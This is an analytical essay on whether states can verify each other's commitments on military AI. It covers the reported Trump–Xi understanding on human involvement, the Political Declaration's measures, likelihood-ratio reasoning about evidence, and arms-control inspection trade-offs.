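# Can Other States Check Whether a Nation Keeps Its AI Principles?

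## What states have promised about AI, and what it means to check a promise

Governments that put artificial intelligence into their armed forces usually publish principles for how they will use it. Common principles include human responsibility for the use of force, testing before and after a system enters service, and respect for the laws of war. A public commitment of this kind is a *stated principle*. Other governments want to know whether a state follows its stated principles, because they may fight alongside its AI systems as allies or face them as rivals. In arms control, states have spent decades working out how to check one another's missiles and chemical plants, but they have not yet agreed on an equivalent for military AI.

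On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the business channel CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a limit to military AI. The presidents had met the day before in Shenzhen, China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the limit as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Bessent ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

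In the same interview, Bessent also put it more broadly, saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI). That would cover much more than the launch of major operations. It is also unclear what "a human involved" would mean. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

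The Chinese accounts of the meeting lack the military clause. In the English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in a passage that doesn't mention armed forces. The fuller Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), which the Chinese military's news site carried, has the same line on AI. It also reports that Trump proposed cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but it includes nothing on who may launch a military operation. Xi had already called for continued human control of AI at the White House on 24 September, eight weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*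 (李 and 颜, 2026).

There is no public joint text on military AI either. The joint document from Shenzhen was a three-way "Declaration toward Peace" with Vladimir Putin. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) summarized its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, resisting international courts and the old pledge about nuclear war, with no mention of AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

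The US may have put the understanding in writing. The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the trip, came out on the day of Bessent's interview. But a fact sheet is still one government's account of what two governments agreed. When Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, each government included that in its own readout. After Shenzhen, only the American side has given an account so far. It is safest to describe the understanding as one side's oral report of something the leaders agreed. The report could easily be accurate, since leaders do agree on things that their press offices leave out, and the idea was already under discussion. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, paired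 an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take.

### The written promises

The most detailed written promise is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a two-page, non-binding text that the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It has ten measures, lettered A to J. Armed forces should adopt principles for responsible use (A). States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within international law (B), have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications (C) and work to minimise unintended bias (D). Personnel should exercise appropriate care (E), and the relevant defence staff should be able to audit a system's methods, data and documentation (F). Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits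 (G). Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H), undergo rigorous testing over its whole life (I) and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways after deployment (J).

Some form of the word "appropriate" appears in six of the ten. None of the ten requires a person to approve a use of force. The closest language is in the preamble, under which states should be accountable for using military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

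Steene and Jenks's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is probably the closest thing to an official commentary on that declaration. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, and both writers say they want to promote it. They explain that "military AI capabilities" includes payroll, accounting and recruiting software as well as weapons. A state could therefore truthfully report a good deal of implementation that involves nothing its rivals worry about. They also point out that measure C, on senior oversight, applies to a system's development and deployment and leaves its use to other measures.

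The February version was in some ways more demanding than the November one, and it gave outsiders more to check. One of its twelve points called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November text dropped that point, along with two smaller phrases. One said that states should "publish" their military AI principles as well as adopt them, and the other included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the care that personnel should take. The February text also called for auditable methods and documentation without naming the auditor. In November, measure F specified that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit them. Steene and Jenks point out that this does not require that anyone outside the state's defence establishment be able to audit anything.

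Only one line sets out what endorsing states owe outsiders. They are to make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". The line sets no deadline, format, recipient or minimum content, so a press release would probably satisfy it. Steene and Jenks comment on every lettered measure, but on this line and the other closing commitments they offer only the general advice to read the whole text together.

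Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration, and the list reached 58 by the end of 2024. China and Russia are not on it. The Declaration's current status in Washington is unclear, as there seems to be no public record of the Trump administration withdrawing or renewing the American endorsement. Since the text has no legal force, it can lapse without anyone cancelling it. A foreign government would be wise to treat it as dormant until an American official acts on it.

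One reason for thinking so is the administration's behaviour at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. There have been three, each ending in a non-binding document:

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | about 60 | endorsed | endorsed |
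| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | endorsed | did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | did not endorse | did not endorse |

These documents have tended to get weaker over time, although the Seoul document restored the nuclear clause that had been dropped from the Political Declaration. China declined to endorse the Seoul document, but two months later in Lima it affirmed much the same principle as that clause. So a refusal to sign is weak evidence of what a state thinks of a principle, and a signature may not be much stronger evidence.

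The UN General Assembly has moved more slowly and with far wider support. Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. It passed 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later, Resolution 80/58 arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva during 2026. Both resolutions focus on discussion, as one would expect of texts that most states could support.

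Britain has proposed a more ambitious agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. On 30 November 2026, in a statement titled "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek the Compact. The mention of independent checks sets it apart, but for now it is a plan for a negotiation. Who would check whom, and whether it would cover armed forces, have not been settled.

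None of the agreed texts provides for outside verification. They don't establish inspectors or a right to ask questions, and they don't require states to let others judge their evidence. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, doesn't provide for outside verification either.

### Checking, and things that resemble it

*Compliance* means acting as a commitment requires, whatever the motive. A country that keeps a human in every launch decision only because its generals distrust the software complies just as fully as one that does so on principle. This makes checking easier, because the checker can look at conduct without having to judge sincerity.

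*Monitoring* is the collection of evidence, such as a satellite photograph, an intercepted message, a visit to a base, or a file of computer logs. *Verification* includes monitoring, but also means judging from the evidence whether another party complies, using methods that would still work if that party wanted to cheat. That last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, a defence ministry's annual account of its legal reviews is a *self-report*, a state's own account of its compliance that no outsider has checked. It may be accurate and useful, but a ministry that had skipped the reviews could publish the same document.

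The Shenzhen understanding shows how far apart monitoring and verification can be. If a country launches a major military operation, its rivals will usually notice, often within minutes. But they cannot verify from orbit whether a person decided on it, because an order from a general and an order from a program can set the same aircraft moving. The evidence that would settle the question is in command centres, message logs and the memories of a few officers.

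A *confidence-building measure*, or CBM, is an exchange of information, a notification or a contact meant to reduce misreading between states. It does not provide proof of compliance. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports one example, the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. If a software fault sends a drone over a border, a quick call may stop the other side from taking it for an attack. Such a channel is worth having even if neither government believes anything the other says about its principles. It becomes a problem when officials present a dialogue as a check, because a state can attend every meeting and still break all its commitments.

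### Rivals and allies

An ally mostly worries about competence. If Dutch officers are to act on targets that an American system proposes, the Dutch government will want to know how often the system is wrong, whether lawyers reviewed it and whether the operators can overrule it in the time they have, because Dutch soldiers and ministers may have to answer for the result at home. Allies also have sources of information that no rival has, such as liaison officers, joint exercises, shared purchases of equipment and sometimes classified test results. But they are often reluctant to press. Asking a partner for proof suggests that its word is not good enough, and an ally that finds something bad then has to decide what to do about it.

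A rival worries about intent. Chinese and American planners would each want to know whether the other country would let software start a strike in a crisis because software is faster. Neither would care much about bias in a promotion-screening tool, though measure D of the Political Declaration covers it. A rival's access is also much more limited. It has to rely on satellites, spies, published doctrine, purchasing notices, and whatever it can learn by watching the other side fight. Most of these sources reveal more about what a system can do than about what rules its operators follow.

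The Political Declaration's endorsers are largely American allies and partners, who could in principle look at one another's systems quite closely. The Shenzhen understanding, however, is between the two powers with the most reason to doubt each other and the least access to each other's systems.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Some evidence ought to change an observer's mind about compliance and some ought not to, and there is a simple measure of the difference. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the state complies than if it does not:

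likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the state complies) ÷ P(evidence, if it violates)

A ratio above 1 is evidence of compliance, a ratio below 1 is evidence of violation, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is uninformative. The observer updates the odds of compliance by multiplying them by the ratio, which is the odds form of Bayes' rule.

In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is breaking its commitment. An available inspection catches 60% of violations and gives a false alarm for 10% of states that comply. Among 100 such states, 20 would be violating and 80 complying. The inspection would flag 12 violators and 8 compliers, so an alarm raises the chance of violation from 20% to 60% (12 in 20). It would clear the other 8 violators and 72 compliers, so a clean result lowers the chance to 10% (8 in 80).

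The ratios give the same answers. A clean result has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 9 to 1. An alarm has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or one sixth, which turns the same 4 to 1 odds into 2 to 3.

Suppose the state simply announces that it keeps humans in charge. If compliers and violators would all make that announcement, the announcement's ratio is 1 and the chance of violation stays at 20%. If one in twenty violators refused to lie, the chance would fall to about 19%, a change too small to matter to a defence planner.

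The observer's starting point matters a great deal, and here the difference between allies and rivals comes back. The same inspection, read by three observers with different starting suspicions, leaves them in very different places:

| Observer's starting chance of violation | After a clean inspection | After an alarm | After a statement anyone would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (a trusting ally) | 2% | 24% | 5% |
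| 20% (the case above) | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% (a suspicious rival) | 31% | 86% | 50% |

The trusting ally who hears an alarm should still think it is probably false. The rival who sees a clean result should remain more worried than the middle observer was before the inspection. An inspection that misses 40% of violations isn't good enough to reassure someone who starts at even odds, and that person should want a better inspection or several of them. Several inspections help if their errors are independent. In that case, a second clean result would lower the middle observer's estimate of the chance of a violation from 10% to about 5%. But if the first inspection missed a violation because the state had hidden it at a site the inspectors never visit, the second will miss it for the same reason, and its clean result should barely change anyone's estimate.

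Bessent's remark is weak evidence of American compliance. A US official would very likely say that humans stay in charge whether or not every command followed the rule, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The Chinese readouts don't mention the military clause, which should slightly lower confidence that Xi agreed to it in the form Bessent described. The omission is somewhat more likely if Xi did not agree, but it is also quite likely if he did, because readouts are short and selective, and the officials who drafted them may have thought Xi's general line about human control was enough. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Beijing's own readout of that meeting included the clause, that would be much stronger evidence that both sides hold the understanding, because a government that had never agreed to the clause would have little reason to publish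 it. Even then, the readout would not be evidence of who, or what, gives the order to launch.

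## Turning a stated value into a claim that could be found false

Evidence can only count for or against a claim that rules something out. "We use AI responsibly" rules out very little, because almost any conduct fits some reading of "responsibly". A more precise claim would be "Every strike by this command in March had a named officer's approval in the log before launch", which a single strike without that approval would make false. Turning the vague claim into the precise one takes several steps, and governments tend to publish only the early ones.

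A government starts with a value, such as the belief that people should answer for the use of force. It writes a policy that turns the value into an instruction. Officials set up a procedure that fixes who does what and when, and engineers build a system with certain properties, meaning things it can and can't do. Conduct is what soldiers and machines then do in the field.

American policy on autonomous weapons provides an example of each step. The written policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and, according to the public record, last revised in January 2023. According to a summary by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), its main requirement is that designers let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Steene and Jenks explain that the procedure includes reviews by senior officials,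 with some exceptions, before formal development of an autonomous weapon and again before fielding. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) listed the properties that the procedures are meant to secure: a weapon should work as intended, stay within a set area, allow termination and resist an enemy's manipulation.

The requirement covers the weapon's design and leaves out the conduct that the value was about. A crew can operate a weapon that *allows* human judgment without exercising any. Another line in the directive does cover the people who authorize and operate these weapons, but its standard is "appropriate care", which reintroduces the vague word "appropriate".

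| Step | Evidence an outsider might get | What can go missing before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Speeches, summit readouts, signatures | Firm content, if the drafters could only agree on "appropriate" |
| Written policy | Published directives, leaks, budget papers | Application, through waivers, exceptions and secret annexes |
| Procedure | Job titles, course schedules, testimony, allied visits | Substance, if an office holds every review and rejects nothing |
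| System property | Test results, captured equipment, joint exercises | Use, if operators ignore a safeguard or switch it off |
| Conduct | Satellite images, intercepts, wreckage, strike patterns | No further step, but the decision behind the act usually stays hidden |

The evidence near the top of the table is the easiest to get but the least informative, since states that keep their principles and states that violate them would both produce nearly all of it. Evidence lower down is more informative and can sometimes refute a claim outright. Suppose a state claims that its drones cannot choose a target without a live link to an operator, and one of them picks out and hits a moving truck after jamming has cut the link. That single observation refutes the claim because the state said "cannot", whereas no single observation could refute a claim that relied on the word "appropriate".

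The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order of 5 June on AI in national security, is an example of a government trying to turn values into properties. It directs agencies to assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines all four words. Controllability means that people can watch how a system runs and what results from it, and can "take corrective action" when necessary. Reliability means performing without failure "under given conditions".

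An engineer could work with these definitions, but would have to ask how fast the correction must come and who picks the conditions. An operator who can correct a system only after it has fired would arguably satisfy the definition of controllability, and none of the four properties requires human approval.

### Auditing, training and testing

Three measures of the Political Declaration differ in how easily they can be turned into claims that other states could check. Measure F, on auditing, is the hardest for outsiders to check because it makes the state's own defence personnel the only auditors. The value behind it is that a military should understand what it has built or bought. A policy might require every programme to keep records of its data and design, and a procedure might require an audit before the military accepts a system. The relevant property is traceability, which Richard (2026),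 in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*, a summary of a UN panel, defines as the capacity to follow an audit trail back through a system's data, architecture and training.

A state could make a stated value falsifiable by announcing, for example, that its auditors had examined 14 of its 20 targeting systems in a year and sent three back. Outsiders would not see the audits, but they might learn whether the audit office exists, how many people it employs and whether it has delayed any programme.

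Purchases from private companies offer another way to check. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the June memorandum, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Measure F covers data sources as well as design documents. If a contract kept a model's training data hidden from the buyer's own staff, the measure would fail, and a foreign government that obtained the contract could tell. The fact sheet gives no terms, so it doesn't show whether any of the eight agreements does this.

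Measure G, on training, is meant to reduce automation bias, the habit of agreeing with a machine without thinking. The June memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security staff. A curriculum is good evidence of a policy, and attendance records are evidence of a procedure. But a person can attend a course and learn nothing from it, so the important test is whether trained operators catch the machine's mistakes.

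An override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, is by itself a poor measure of how well they check the machine. A low rate could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The rate is more useful if the machine's error rate is known. If a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations and operators reject only 20, they have let at least 30 errors through. A better method is to plant wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. A state could then claim that its crews reject nine in ten planted errors, and an ally at the exercise could find that claim false.

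Even a crew that passes may behave differently in its own unit. One of Richard's panellists described "trust by proxy", in which junior leaders judge a system by watching their peers and superiors instead of assessing it themselves. Even good training probably can't do much if a senior officer in the unit approves everything.

Measure I, on testing over a system's whole life, is the most promising of the three, because tests have dates and results. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be more rigorous where failure would do more damage. The June memorandum also ordered standard test methods within 120 days, to be published "where appropriate". A checkable form of the promise would be that no model reaches a targeting system until a test team has signed a report on that exact version.

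Test results can still mislead. Richard reports that a panellist distinguished accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on a particular set of test cases, from predictability, the ability to anticipate how a weapon will function across all the circumstances in which people expect to use it. A system could identify 98% of tanks correctly in desert photographs and be useless in snow. A government that published the 98% figure would be reporting accuracy truthfully, but readers would be wrong to treat it as a forecast of how the system would perform in a winter war.

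Dates are harder to misread. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) called for the latest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of public release. If that happens, outsiders will know that the military tested a given version for at most 30 days, unless the company provided it before release. Thirty days may be enough to test an office assistant, but for software that helps choose targets, it would be hard to reconcile with Steene and Jenks's reading of measure I. The same strategy listed "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Gallego's letter asked what would reduce the risks if a new directive shortened testing.

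### What counts as a human being involved

Bessent gave a third version of the Shenzhen understanding in the same interview as the narrow one, about launching major operations, and the broad one, about "any military decisions". AsiaOne quotes him as saying that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." Suppose a president orders a war to begin and software then picks every target for a month. A human ordered the launch, so the narrow version is satisfied. The third version probably isn't, and the broad one clearly isn't.

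Even if the two governments agreed on one version, they would still have to decide what counts as involvement. The following cases are invented, but none requires exotic technology.

If an officer approves 300 machine-chosen targets in an hour, each gets an average of 12 seconds. A human is involved in every decision, and the log will have the officer's name beside all 300. But whether the officer decided anything depends on what happened before each target reached the screen. Twelve seconds might be enough to confirm the work of analysts who spent a day on a target, but it is far too short to assess one from scratch. Richard's panellists worried about this kind of case. They thought that people with only a loose idea of a system's accuracy trust it too much, and so take less time to decide, including in targeting.

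This case is more checkable than it looks, because the average time per approval has a ceiling:

average review time ≤ (officers on duty × 3,600 seconds) ÷ approvals per hour

A rival could use strike counts and staffing to show that a state had broken a promise of "at least three minutes of review by an officer who has seen the imagery", but not a promise of "human involvement". At three minutes a target, 300 approvals an hour would need 15 officers. If the rival counts 300 strikes in an hour and learns from an intercepted roster that only two officers were on duty, it can work out that they spent an average of at most 24 seconds on each target. The rival would also need to be sure that the strikes were approved at the same pace as they happened, since officers could have approved a list of targets the week before.

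The next case is a weapon with two modes. In supervised mode, an operator confirms each shot. In unsupervised mode, the weapon fires at whatever matches its target description inside a set area. A software setting switches between them. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, points out that the American categories of autonomous weapon rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets. Changing the setting therefore changes the weapon's category, but the weapon looks the same from a satellite. An inspector who finds it in supervised mode learns only that it was in that mode during the inspection.

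A useful promise would have to be about the setting. It could specify who may change the setting, whether two people must agree, and whether the weapon keeps a record that nobody in the unit can erase. A state could also build the weapon without an unsupervised mode, but most armed forces would resist that because the mode is most valuable when jamming has cut the link to the operator. Under Bessent's wording about launches, a lawyer could also argue that the person who changes the setting counts as the human involved in everything the weapon does afterwards.

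In the hardest case, an AI recommends a plan and a general signs it. The records are perfect, and no weapon has acted without an order. But the software may have chosen which options the general saw, estimated the casualties for each and supplied the warning that made the matter urgent. An observer would want to know whether the general would have refused a bad plan. A signature can't show this, but a history of rejected plans or an exercise with planted errors might.

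This is probably where practice is heading. Agent Network, one of the lead projects in the January strategy, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." (A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) A rule about weapons doesn't obviously cover software that only advises. One of Richard's panellists held people responsible in such cases, arguing that civilian harm comes more from humans outsourcing control than from any property of the systems. If that is right, inspecting the software would miss much of what causes the harm.

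The word "major" is also unclear. It covers an invasion, but it isn't clear whether it covers a cyberattack on a port, the sinking of an unmanned boat, or forty small strikes that would each be minor alone. Bessent may have meant to leave out missile defence, where an interceptor may have to fire within seconds, and a sensible agreement would exclude it explicitly. A list of specific actions would be easier to check than the word "major". The two governments could agree, for instance, that no weapon will strike the other's territory, satellites or command centres unless an officer of a stated rank has first approved that strike. The proof would still be inside each country's command system, but both sides would at least know what had to be proved.

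### The argument that nobody can verify values

A sceptic could say that all this precision misses the point, because the thing promised was a value. The argument goes like this:

1. Values are dispositions, either in people's minds or in the habits of institutions.
2. Outsiders see only behaviour.
3. The same behaviour fits many different dispositions.
4. Therefore outsiders cannot check values.

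The claim about dispositions is plausible, but an institution's dispositions can be easier to check than a mind's. A ministry's disposition to keep humans in charge consists partly of officers' attitudes and partly of staffing tables, promotion rules, software permissions and locks. If a missile won't fire without a code that two officers hold, some of the disposition is in the hardware. An inspector could examine that hardware, although access may be impossible to get.

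Outsiders mostly see only behaviour, but spies and defectors sometimes supply the deliberations behind a decision, and allies may sit in the room. A tester with access could also copy a targeting program and run the copy through an invented crisis to see what it does, which nobody can do with a general. The result would be useful only if the tested program was the same as the one in the field.

The third premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Behaviour that *fits* two dispositions may be much more likely under one of them. Suppose that 90% of states that value human control would pay for enough officers to review every target, and that 30% of states that don't value it would do so anyway, perhaps to please an ally. Adequate staffing fits both kinds of state, but it has a likelihood ratio of 3. An observer who started at even odds should now put the probability that the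 state values human control at 75%. The sceptic needs the stronger premise that all observable behaviour is *equally* likely whatever a state's values are. That premise is hard to believe, and it would also mean that nobody could ever learn whether a neighbour was honest.

Outsiders can't be certain of a state's values, but the same is true of most things about other states. More importantly, they seldom need to know those values. A Chinese planner who wants to predict whether American software could start a strike in a crisis over Taiwan needs to know whether American officers would prevent it, but doesn't need to know their reasons.

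The sceptic can fairly reply that motives matter again when conditions change. A military that keeps humans in charge because its software is poor may stop when the software improves, and one that does so because it has plenty of time to decide may stop when it has only four minutes. In peacetime, neither would look different from a military that would keep the rule under any conditions. If a command runs 300 exercises without a violation, standard statistics give 95% confidence that its violation rate is below about 1%, but only in conditions like those of the exercises, and no exercise fully reproduces a war.

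States have broken much firmer promises than the Shenzhen one under this sort of pressure. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States accepted a binding rule that, with narrow exceptions, submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Japan could have learned very little about that decision from the previous eleven years of American compliance.

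The rejoinder is right about peacetime records, but it is less convincing against evidence about what a state would be *able* to do under pressure. A command could keep its promise in a war if it had enough reviewers for wartime numbers of targets and communications that would survive an attack. Without them, it would have to break the promise or stop fighting, whatever its officers believe. Observers should therefore ask whether a state's exercises include cut communications links, short warning times and large numbers of targets. A technical barrier to breaking the promise is better evidence than a habit of keeping it, provided that the state can't remove the barrier with a software update.

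### When a promise keeps its name and changes its meaning

A state can also keep the words of a promise but change what they refer to, as the Pentagon did recently with the phrase "Responsible AI". In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, records that a 2021 memorandum set out six areas of work under the name "Responsible AI" and that a 2022 plan divided them into 64 tasks. By then, the phrase meant a programme for building the principles into each stage of a system's life.

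The January 2026 strategy has a paragraph on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" that bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" and requires it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Usage policies are the rules AI companies set for their customers, and some restrict military uses. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and told the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy.

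Suppose a foreign government obtains a contract in which an AI company forbids the use of its model in weapons that choose their own targets. In 2022 the contract would have been mild evidence that the Pentagon was practising Responsible AI, but under the 2026 paragraph it is evidence that someone in the Pentagon has failed to do so. An American official could have truthfully said "we are committed to Responsible AI" in both years.

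There is a reasonable case for the change. A company's terms of service are an odd place to set a country's rules of war, and a government may well think that such limits should come from its laws and chain of command. The word "lawful" is also still a limit. The strategy did not expressly revoke the 2020 principles, and nine months later GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. Both meanings seem to be in use, which makes it harder for anyone abroad to work out what the government is promising when it uses the phrase.

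Directive 3000.09 may be changing too. The June memorandum required an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. There seems to be no public announcement of the updated text. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the current policy may be secret. Frequent review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, and INSS's *Autonomous artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, from a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends one every two to three years. But if a state promises to follow "our policy", it can change what it promised by changing the policy. A state that wanted others to check its promise would name a dated version of the policy and tell them when the policy changed.

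### The shortage of shared terms

Two honest governments can also misunderstand each other even when neither has changed anything. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) call for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. According to an Australian air force summary of their article, they argue that the lack of shared definitions and reliable data is a bigger obstacle to governing military AI than advanced weapons are. The remedies in the summary include common definitions, shared databases and international cooperation.

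There is strong evidence that the terms are poorly defined. The Congressional Research Service finds no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need an update. Richard's panellists named "autonomy", "reliability", "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" among the terms that mean different things to different communities. One noted that American policy rests on appropriate human judgment, which allies may define differently. The panel also discussed negotiated texts in which states agree on the wording but still disagree about what it requires.

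The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. The two teams decided to write parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each side could see exactly what the other meant by its terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American half. This format suits rivals because each side can learn the other's definitions without having to accept them.

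But Warner and Romansky's diagnosis explains only part of the problem. Definitions help when two sides mean different things without knowing it, but not when negotiators have chosen a vague word because a precise one would have ended the talks or because their governments want room to decide later. "Major" may well be such a word. A glossary could record what each government means by it only after that government had decided.

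## Why rivals seldom accept inspection, and how military AI compares with older weapons

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's inspectors into its command centres to check who gives the orders. A Chinese team that could confirm that an American general approves each launch would also learn where the general sits, which links carry the orders and how long they take to arrive. In a war, China could use that information to choose its first targets.

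Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control of every kind. Two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer arms, but they hardly ever do. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that states refuse inspection because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is cheating. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but this does not explain why states refuse the inspections that could end that fear.

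In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. A deal needs a level of openness that meets two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspection must catch cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that inspection must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building the right counter-weapons, than keep the deal.

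The full model runs over many rounds of bargaining, but a one-round simplification keeps the logic. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. A cheat gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if the inspectors catch it, so cheating doesn't pay as long as (1 − *p*) × *G* is no more than *p* × *L*. The inspecting state values the deal at *V*, and inspection gives it a military advantage worth *M* × *p*, which grows as the inspectors see more. It will keep the deal as long as *M* × *p* is no more than *V*. Putting the two conditions together gives:

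G ÷ (G + L) ≤ p ≤ V ÷ M

In an invented example, *G* is 3, *L* is 2 and *V* is 4, so inspectors must catch at least 60% of violations to deter cheating. If the forbidden weapon comes from a factory that makes nothing else, *M* might be 5. That puts the ceiling at 80%, and any inspection that catches between 60% and 80% of violations will support a deal. If the production line moves to a base that also houses the air-defence headquarters, *M* might rise to 10. The ceiling then falls to 40%, below the 60% needed for deterrence, so no level of inspection will support a deal. Neither state has become more hostile or more eager to cheat. The only change is that inspectors would pass the headquarters on their way to the production line.

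If inspectors could learn only the answer to their question, *M* would be zero and there would be no ceiling. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is then always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Inspectors are unnecessary if satellites and spies already catch enough violations. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 this way, since they limited large warships but had no provision for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one.

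### How much the trade-off explains

Iraq is the most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The office that had concealed the weapons also ran Saddam's personal security, so an inspection thorough enough to show that it was no longer hiding any would also have revealed how to get to him. Saddam had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was backing plots to overthrow him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

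Inspection can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its stocks were low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British guarantee against German attack.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. A competing explanation is that states often don't want limits at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it by negotiation, which is less expensive than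 arming. This is less convincing when both sides expect to win the race, because no bargain could then give each of them what it expects to get by competing.

American and Chinese planners may well both feel that way about military AI in general. But they share more of an interest in preventing software from starting a war that neither government chose, so the trade-off probably matters more for the Shenzhen understanding than for a limit on military AI as a whole.

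### Two features of a technology

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two relevant features. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what it looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more when the technology is highly integrated.

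They applied both measures to 24 weapons technologies and compared the results with attempts to control them:

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspection: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection that states can tolerate: nuclear material, chemical weapons | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

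The only agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

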